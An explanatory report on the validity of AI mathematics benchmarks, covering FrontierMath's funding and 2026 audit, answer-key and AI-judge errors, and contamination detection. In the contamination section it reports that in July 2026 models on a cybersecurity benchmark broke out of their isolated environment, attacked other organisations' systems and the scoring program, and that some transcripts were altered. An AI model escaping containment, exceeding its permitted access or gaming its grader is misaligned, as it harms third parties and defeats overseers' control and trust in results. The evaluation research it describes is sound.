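# How well benchmark scores show capability differences between frontier AI models in hard mathematics and specialised fields

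## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions in writing. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time, and recent examples include models in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Benchmarks often test mathematics because hard problems require long chains of exact reasoning and a computer can often check the answer.

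The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. Some evaluators report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This score tends to rise with k, so one model's pass@10 is not comparable with another's pass@1.

Many mathematics benchmarks are final-answer benchmarks, in which a program compares the end result, such as a number, with a reference answer and ignores the reasoning. This is fast and cheap, but a model that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets full marks. A proof has no single end result to compare, so a grader has to read it. Graders usually score proofs from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instructs the grader to give 7 points to a complete and rigorous solution, 6 to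 one with a sound core and small gaps, 1 to substantial progress of a kind listed in the guidelines, and 0 to anything less. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, uses a separate marking scheme for each problem, with points for reaching set checkpoints. A proof by another valid method earns the points of the equivalent checkpoints, and an intermediate claim earns credit only if the proof justifies it. Both sets of instructions are written for a language model acting as the grader.

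### From a score to a claim

Suppose one model solves 90% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark and another solves 85%. Concluding that the first is better at mathematics takes several inferences, and each can fail independently. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report results as if a score and a capability were the same thing. Kearns adds that users and policymakers have little interest in any particular benchmark and want to know whether the system can do mathematics.

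The first assumption is that the marks reflect correct work. If the reference answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous, a model can solve the problem properly and still lose the point.

The next step is to generalise from these questions to others like them. With n questions, the score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, where each s is 1 for a solved question and 0 otherwise. The reader wants to know the expected score, the probability that the model would solve a new question from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this a generalization inference and give three conditions that are together sufficient for it. The questions must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Contamination, the exposure of a model to the questions or answers before or during the test, violates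 the first condition. Small benchmarks may not meet the third. When Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 48 very hard problems, GPT-5 Pro solved one more than Deep Think, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A score also depends on the conditions under which the model is tested. The harness, the software around a model, supplies its tools and prompts and sets how long it may work. The same model may score higher with a calculator or more time to work. Showing that one model is *better* than another also requires questions that can distinguish them. If both solve nearly every question, a real difference in ability will barely show in their scores (a ceiling effect). Very hard questions can also hide a difference if both models fail nearly all of them.

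The next step, from questions of this kind to mathematics, is the widest. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide it into two inferences. An extrapolation inference extends the result to other benchmarks, and requires evidence that performance holds up when the questions and the metric change. A conceptualization inference extends it to the ability itself, and requires an argument that the questions capture what matters about the ability. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which of two models is stronger, although the evidence is about image classifiers. Small differences still call for caution, because the gains between models shrank when experts allowed several correct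 labels per image.

A good score may fail to transfer even if the questions are sound and the model has never seen them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains this with an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that any set of observations fits several rival descriptions, which predict different things about the next case. For example, "this model is good at mathematics" and "this model is good at finding answers that a computer can check" may fit the same results on a final-answer benchmark equally well, but only the first implies that the model can write a proof. Adding more questions of the same type would not show which description is right.

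Reynolds adds that two studies can both be right and still not support a combined conclusion, because they tested different things. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers work well with a product built on that model, but the first tested the model alone and the second tested reviewed drafts. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucination (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The equivalent in mathematics would be to combine a score on exam questions with a report of one successful research collaboration because both concern "mathematics".

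### Validity and reliability

Psychologists and educators met these problems long before AI researchers did, and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. It is a property of the conclusion, not the test, so the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, scores on GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school word problems, are fairly good evidence of a model's ability to solve such problems but much weaker evidence of its logical reasoning in general.

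*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI reports running GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems mentioned above, once through the web app and once through its own harness. The model solved six problems (13%) each time, but only four were the same in both runs, so the two runs together solved eight (a pass@2 of 17%). The total stayed the same while the results on individual problems varied, although the change of harness may account for some of that variation. A reliable score is not necessarily valid, because a model that had memorised the answer key would also get the same high score every time.

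*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes *content validity* as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or only a part that is easy to measure. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many AI evaluators reuse, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well a model handles problems with unwieldy numbers.

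*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability, or "construct", it is meant to measure. For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level problem that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary analysis, the model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allowed models to look up papers, so the solution counts. It is good evidence if the construct is the ability to get hard mathematical answers with the literature at hand, but weaker evidence if the construct is original reasoning.

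*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts results on other tasks that matter. To test it, an evaluator could rank models by their scores on a final-answer benchmark, have experts mark the same models' proofs from 0 to 7, and check how closely the first ranking matches a ranking by proof marks. This type of validity often matters most to someone choosing a model for a job, and establishing it requires data from outside the benchmark.

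### How often benchmarks meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of benchmarking practice. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out articles that did not fit, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers, matched to articles by field, read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

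Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 43% of the articles took at least part of their material from earlier benchmarks, and at least 27% used some convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it measured.

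These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so many of the judgements were debatable. The search also covered only conference papers, so it could have missed benchmarks that companies and research groups publish themselves. Even so, the 16% figure for statistical comparison would still be low after correcting a good deal of reviewer error.

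Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, which does better than most.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear definition, but no separate measure of reading comprehension and reasoning |
| Measure that and nothing else | Slips in arithmetic can cost points; the authors gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one |
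| Choose representative questions | Varied questions, with human checks; no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not arise, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No held-out set; models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, repeated runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
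| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with earlier sets of problems; says little on how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

The low scores on new questions suggest that part of the rise in GSM8K scores came from models' exposure to its questions during training. This might have been discovered earlier if GSM8K had had a held-out set from the start, meaning questions that the benchmark's owner keeps from developers so that models cannot be trained on them.

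### FrontierMath

A more basic problem with GSM8K was that by late 2024 the best models solved over 90% of it. They also solved over 90% of MATH, a harder set drawn from school competitions. Evaluators responded with harder problems, first from recent contests such as AIME and the IMO and then at the level of mathematical research. Each change restored some of the difference between models' scores for a time. Leading models solved less than 2% of the research-level benchmark FrontierMath when it appeared in November 2024, but their scores have since risen towards its ceiling. This is one reason evaluators now also set problems that nobody has solved, as in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

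This report returns to FrontierMath often because its history includes almost every difficulty described above. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, IMO question writers and Fields Medallists. The problems had to be new and unpublished, with answers that a program could check (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each answer also had to be a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics. Other experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity, but a 2026 audit still found errors in 42% of them.

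Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and those in Tier 4 can take weeks. Since the post-audit revision, there have been 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI has made twelve of these public as samples and normally reports scores on the private ones.

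In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds per run. To answer, it submits a short Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the result, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), counting both what it reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message.

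This design makes grading nearly automatic, but it also limits what a score can show. The benchmark excludes theorems whose proofs don't produce a number or formula to submit as an answer, though proving such theorems is much of what mathematicians do. A correct answer also gets the same credit even if the model guessed an intermediate step from a pattern in its computations.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath complicates comparisons between companies. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI did not make this public until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologised there and said that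 the contract had barred the group from naming its funder earlier. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI concedes that it could at least have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company able to run the questions in-house could still use the results to choose between versions of a model, and so tune its work to the benchmark without training on it. No other developer has the same access. Before the 2026 revision, OpenAI held the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest, so only the 20 remaining Tier 4 problems were as new to OpenAI as to its competitors.

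## Checking the questions, the answer key and the grading

Auditors of a benchmark first look for answer-key errors, which are faults in a question or its reference answer (the "key") that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The grader, the program or AI model that compares an answer with the key, can also make mistakes.

### How to audit a benchmark

The most thorough audit is to have experts re-solve every question without seeing the key. This is rarely practical in hard mathematics, since a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours to weeks. Strong AI models can do a first pass that takes less expert time. The auditor runs several models on each question and flags any question where they agree with one another but not with the key. This method suits FrontierMath because most of its answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so two models are unlikely to reach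 the same wrong answer by accident. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models answered 281718171540 to a public sample problem. That answer was correct for the problem as printed, but the printed statement contained an error.

The flags then go to experts, because models can give the same wrong answer if they share a misreading or have all learned the same mistake from their training text. Experts can correct or remove the questions they confirm are faulty, and may have to set others aside as disputed. This method misses faults in questions that are too hard for the models, and mistakes that the models share with the question's author. An auditor can estimate how many of these remain by asking experts to re-solve a random sample of the unflagged questions.

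If only the answer key or the grader was wrong, the auditor can grade the old answers again, but if the problem statement was wrong, the models need to be run again because they answered a different question. Epoch AI did both in January 2026, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. For the problem with a faulty grader, re-grading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it. For the problem with a faulty statement, Epoch AI ran the corrected version on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it.

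The last step is to publish the corrected benchmark under a new version number, with a list of changes. Without a new version number, readers may compare scores from before and after the corrections and mistake the effect of the corrections for progress in the models.

### The FrontierMath audit of 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath rose a great deal over 19 months, mostly because it looked harder.

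| Date | Basis of the estimate | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second expert reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Estimate made at the original release | 7% |
| October 2025 | Errors known but not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Corrections and removals in version 2 | 42% |

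Besiroglu and colleagues gave the first of these figures and compared it with the error rate in ImageNet. Both October 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which used 10% in its own calculations to be cautious. The 2% figure included only errors that someone had already noticed, so it was a lower bound. It is less clear why the second reviews found so few errors. Part of the reason may be that a reviewer who reads the author's solution can easily make the same mistake, and few reviewers have days to spend deriving an answer independently.

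On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a full human review. The final count was higher than the number of flags, although experts usually reject some flags in such reviews. Either the AI-assisted review had not finished in May or the human reviewers found more errors themselves.

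Version 2 came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, it changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 43% of those in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems but only 4% of the faulty ones in the lower tiers, which suggests that research-level problems are harder to repair.

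Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the new version, describes the errors as "small but critical". It reports that all scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### How wrong keys lower scores

Suppose that a share e of the keys is wrong and that a model solves a share p of the sound questions. If correct work never matches a wrong key, the model's expected score is

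score = p × (1 − e)

Even a perfect model, with p = 1, can score only about 1 − e. The limit is approximate because a model sometimes matches a wrong key, either by making the same mistake as the question's author or by guessing. Guessing matters more on multiple-choice questions than on FrontierMath. If a model scores well above 1 − e, it may have seen the key. The same suspicion has arisen about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

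Because 38% of the problems in the old Tier 4 were faulty, a model that did the mathematics correctly could have scored at most about 62% on it, and so could not have matched Claude Fable 5's 88%.

GPT-5.5 has the largest reported change of any single model. Its score rose from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that compiled scores from news reports and a secondary leaderboard. Epoch AI's announcement confirms the direction of the change but does not give these two figures. If they are correct and GPT-5.5 can solve 72.5% of sound problems, the formula predicts an old score of 0.725 × 0.62, or about 45%. The wrong answer keys would therefore explain about 27 points of the 37-point rise and leave 10 unexplained.

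Ten points on the 48 private problems of the old Tier 4 is about five problems. The difference could be due to chance, since a model does not solve exactly the same problems each time it runs, or to different settings in the two runs. The repaired problems may also have been easier for models than the rest. An AI-assisted review is most likely to catch an error when the AI can solve the problem, so it will tend to send solvable problems for repair. If all 19 faulty problems were private, the old set had 29 sound private problems, of which GPT-5.5 solved at most 17. The 12 repaired problems bring the new private set to 41. If GPT-5.5 solved the same 17 and all 12 repaired problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%, which is very close to the reported score. It is unlikely to have solved all 12, so the explanation is probably a mixture of the three.

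The same article gives a second pair of Tier 4 scores, for Google's AI co-mathematician, which went from 48% to 75.6%. The formula predicts an old score of 47%, so it accounts for the change almost exactly. However, the earlier run did not have the computation limits that applied to other models, which may have raised the old score.

The error rate also changes how to read older results. Before the audit, Epoch AI had reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3. Because the errors capped scores at about 57%, GPT-5.4 Pro may already have been solving close to 87% of the sound problems.

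In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 the models of that time could solve. It ran GPT-5 on them 32 times. The share solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then sampled ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Across all the runs of all models that Epoch AI had on file, 165 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models probably could not solve about 20% of the problems.

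The 57% is almost exactly the ceiling that the audit later implied. This may be partly a coincidence, since models could have earned credit on some faulty problems and missed some sound ones. But wrong answer keys would produce the same flattening curve as problems that are too hard, because more attempts don't help when the grader rejects the right answer. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been faulty. A question that strong models fail hundreds of times in a row is worth auditing.

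### Why the rankings hardly changed

If wrong keys affect all models equally, they multiply every score by 1 − e, where e is the share of keys that are wrong. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink. On a benchmark with 42% of its keys wrong, two models that solve 80% and 70% of sound questions would score about 46.4% and 40.6%. The gap falls from 10 points to about 6, which is harder to distinguish from chance with the same number of questions.

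Real errors affect models less evenly than this. A wrong answer key doesn't lower the score of a model that could not have solved the question anyway, so the strongest models lose the most. The January repairs to Tier 4 are a small example, because only versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 solved the repaired problems. Each repaired problem was worth about two percentage points on a set of 48, enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. A stable ranking after a large audit is good evidence about models that are far apart, but much weaker evidence about models with close scores.

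### Keeping only the questions that models fail

People who build hard benchmarks often test candidate questions on a strong model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This removes easy questions, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept.

Take 1,000 candidate questions, of which 10% have wrong keys, and a filtering model that solves 90% of the sound ones. The model appears to fail all 100 faulty questions. It solves 810 of the 900 sound questions and fails the other 90. The benchmark keeps the 190 questions it failed, and 100 of them, or 53%, are faulty. In general, the faulty share after filtering is

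e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

where p is now the share of sound questions that the filtering model solves. The problem gets worse as the filter gets better:

| Sound questions the filter solves | Faulty share among questions kept, if 10% were faulty at the start |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

The formula also applies to a strong model's failures on a finished benchmark. On the old Tiers 1 to 3, a model that solved 87% of the sound problems would have appeared to fail about half of all the problems, and about 85% of those failures would have been due to faults in the benchmark. Anyone studying the failures to find the model's weaknesses would mostly have been studying the question writers' errors.

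Filtering also biases the benchmark against the model used as the filter. Suppose a second model is equally able, solving 90% of sound questions, but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would solve 81 of the 90 sound questions that the first model failed, and so score 43% on the filtered benchmark. The first model scores zero on the answers used for filtering, though it would do somewhat better on a fresh attempt because some of its failures were due to chance.

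The independence assumption exaggerates the effect, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. When Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. Greater overlap in failures reduces the second model's advantage. Still, benchmark builders should say which models they filtered against, and readers should be wary of comparing those models with others. Auditing the questions after filtering also helps, because there are fewer to check and a larger share of them are faulty.

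### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions from many fields, whose organisers selected questions that leading models of the time had failed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that the answer key was likely wrong for about 30% of the chemistry and biology questions (cited in *HLE-Verified*, 2026). If that estimate is right, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 70% on them.

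An error rate of 30% could arise even if the question writers were careful. If the filter removed 80% of the sound questions and none of the flawed ones, an initial error rate of 8% would rise to about 30%. The estimate covers only two subjects and gives little evidence about the mathematics questions, where a reviewer can check an answer by proof instead of searching the experimental literature.

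*HLE-Verified* revises the whole exam and measures how faults in the original distorted models' reported accuracy and calibration. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Errors in the answer key distort both measures. A model that is 95% sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, so a benchmark with many errors will make good models seem worse calibrated than they are.

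The revision leaves some questions in a disputed set for others to help resolve, and proposes continuous maintenance, with structured records and rules for contributions. This is sensible for specialised fields, where experts may disagree about the answer. The revision also means that more than one version of the exam is now in use, so a score is hard to interpret unless the developer says which version it comes from.

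### Errors by AI judges

FrontierMath uses a program to check answers, and such programs can also be faulty, including those that check solutions to open problems. Many other benchmarks accept free-form answers and use a language model, or "judge", to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied how much difference the judge makes, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems taken from contest pages and the Art of Problem Solving website and forum.

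To clean the problems first, the team had a mathematician with doctoral-level training check every statement twice to see that it contained a question, could be solved from the information given and had an answer that a judge could check against a key. The resulting dataset, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%). Many edits were small, such as fixing broken formatting, and others restored missing information. The team also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading because they depend on an image, ask for a proof or an estimate, or are duplicates or otherwise defective.

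Flaws in the tagged problems can cause good answers to be marked wrong. One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the figure, and the judge marked the reply incorrect. GPT-5 replied similarly to 28 of the 61 image problems. One of the study's two judges marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong. On another problem, which asks for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned about 18 points under the contest's own scoring rule, but it got no credit because it did not match the exact value. Errors can also help a model. One question asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem at a certain 2023 contest. This can't be worked out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 correctly answered 22, which suggests that they may have been in its training data.

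Ballon and colleagues set aside the tagged problems, ran five models on the remaining 4,181, and had two judges grade the same answers. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI.

| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
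| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first when the judge changed. With either judge, the leader was more than three points ahead of the next model, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Either judge's scores alone would have given good statistical grounds for naming a winner, even though the two judges put different models first. The intervals account for the limited number of questions but not for mistakes by the judge.

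The two judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. On these problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about four points higher. This makes comparisons between frontier models less reliable, because they depend mostly on hard questions.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where both the problem and the key were sound. It had usually treated two equal expressions as different. In one case, the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 had written (3 + √93)/6. Other equalities were much harder to recognise, for example that a sum of n terms always equals n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number.

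Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so if they were right whenever they agreed, Omni-Judge misgraded about 7% of all GPT-5's answers. That is still larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the table. GPT-5's total changed by only one point because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Two judges can therefore give similar totals while marking different answers correct.

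GPT-5 mini was clearly the better judge, but on the cleaned problems the mathematicians checked only its grading of GPT-5, a closely related model. It might do worse on answers from other developers' models. The results on the tagged problems are somewhat reassuring, because the team examined all 176 disagreements there, across all five models. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 6.8% of them and Omni-Judge in 64.8%. The remaining cases were too ambiguous to judge or had no reference answer. Even a better judge can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (2, 9), and GPT-5 described them all correctly. GPT-5 mini had been instructed to trust the key, so it marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for bad reasons.

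Of the 100 disagreements in the sample, 14 involved a faulty problem or an incorrect or incomplete key. The cleaning had not covered the reference answers, so it could not have caught most of these. The rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because disagreements are more likely when the problem or key is faulty. For the same reason, disagreements are useful for finding questions to audit. Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges on contested questions and allowing outcomes other than right and wrong, so that a model can get credit for pointing out that a question has no answer.

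## Testing whether a model has seen the questions

Once the answer key is known to be correct, an evaluator needs to check whether the model was exposed to the questions or answers before or during the test. This exposure, called contamination, usually raises scores, whereas errors in the answer key lower them. Because developers train on different data, contamination can raise one model's score more than another's, so a contaminated model may rank above a better one.

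Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that what counts as contamination depends on the ability the score is meant to measure. Access to information is contamination only if it lets a model reach the answer without using that ability. For example, FrontierMath's rules allow a model to look up papers, but looking up the answer key would be cheating.

### How models are exposed

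Most exposure probably happens in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Much of this text comes from the web, where people copy public benchmarks into code repositories, papers and forum posts. Paraphrases and translations of a question can help a model almost as much as the original. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

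Developers then train the model further on example answers (fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct results. Benchmark questions can enter either stage, directly or indirectly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak when a developer trains on bundled datasets or on the output of another model that has seen the questions.

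A developer may also have direct access to the test, as OpenAI has to most of FrontierMath. When an outsider tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and evaluators generally have to trust it not to keep them for training.

Finally, a model can find the answers during the test. They may be in the test environment, for instance in a software project's version history, or the model may find the benchmark through a web search. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were attacking the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues recommend cutting off network access and reading the transcripts of each run. Neither measure would have been enough in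 July, because the models escaped the isolation and some of the transcripts had been altered.

A held-out set protects only the questions themselves. A private medical benchmark written from published case reports is still exposed if the reports are in the training data. New questions may also follow such a familiar pattern that a model can solve them without the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues had two people check what 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers, disclosed about each kind of exposure. No document covered every kind. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the more detailed results are uncertain.

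### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. For most frontier models, only the developer has the access needed to do this. A program splits each question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and searches every training document for the same runs.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes such a search. The team looked for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and removed the documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores. The highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, in the fine-tuning data for reasoning, where removal was unfinished when the team collected its figures. A low rate can still mean that the data contains many benchmark questions, because a single document can contain a whole benchmark. The share of benchmark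 questions that appear in the training data would be more informative.

A search for overlapping text produces false positives when a question shares a stock phrase or a source with text that doesn't contain the question. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, which will overlap with the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia. False negatives are probably the larger problem, since the search misses paraphrases and translations. In mathematics, renaming the variables or rewriting a formula may be enough to hide a match. Requiring longer matches reduces the false positives but misses more altered copies.

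Benchmark owners can make copies easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then filter documents containing the string out of their training data, and an auditor can ask a model to reproduce it. A model that does so has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though that document may have been a web page about the benchmark with no questions on it. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string, which is likely when people post individual problems online.

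*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues) plants marked questions in the test set instead. A model that trains on the set learns to give a planted answer whenever a question carries a mark, so the auditor only needs to read the model's answers. If there were four different marks, each with a planted answer chosen at random from ten options, a model that had never seen the set would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving all four planted answers. The owner has to add the marks before publishing the benchmark, so the method does not help with benchmarks already published without them, and a developer who spotted the marked questions could remove them.

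### Asking the model to complete a question

An auditor without access to the training data can give the model the first part of a question and check whether it continues with the original wording. This completion test works through an ordinary chat interface. A model that reproduces an unusual sentence word for word has very likely seen it, but a formulaic ending such as "find the remainder when N is divided by 1000" is easy to guess. The test also misses many questions the model has seen, because a model can benefit from a question without being able to recite it.

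In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a completion test and 17 other methods detect whether a model has seen a text. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is entirely public, so they knew which texts the models had seen. They matched these with unseen texts of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and date. For each method they calculated the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen text than to a randomly chosen unseen one. The completion test's AUC was 0.49, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

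### Token probabilities and Min-K%

Language models assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Pretraining raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, so a text that the model finds unusually predictable may be one it has seen. The best-known test based on this idea is Min-K% Prob, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It looks only at the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few words that surprise the model. The steps are:

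1. Run the text through the model and record the log probability of each token.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities (the study used 20%).
3. Average their log probabilities.

As a formula,

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the selected tokens and E is their number. A result closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. For example, if the two least probable tokens in a ten-token question have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the result is about −4.3. If the model had memorised the question and gave them 0.5 and 0.6, it would be about −0.6.

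In the original study, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72. However, the "seen" texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the "unseen" ones described events from 2023 or later, so the two sets also differed in date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could separate the seen and unseen texts in such datasets without using the language model. Part of the apparent success of Min-K% may therefore have come from the difference in dates. With a cleaner split, *CheckMIABench* (2026) found that no method was significantly better than chance on the smaller models in the open Pythia family (up to 2.8 billion parameters).

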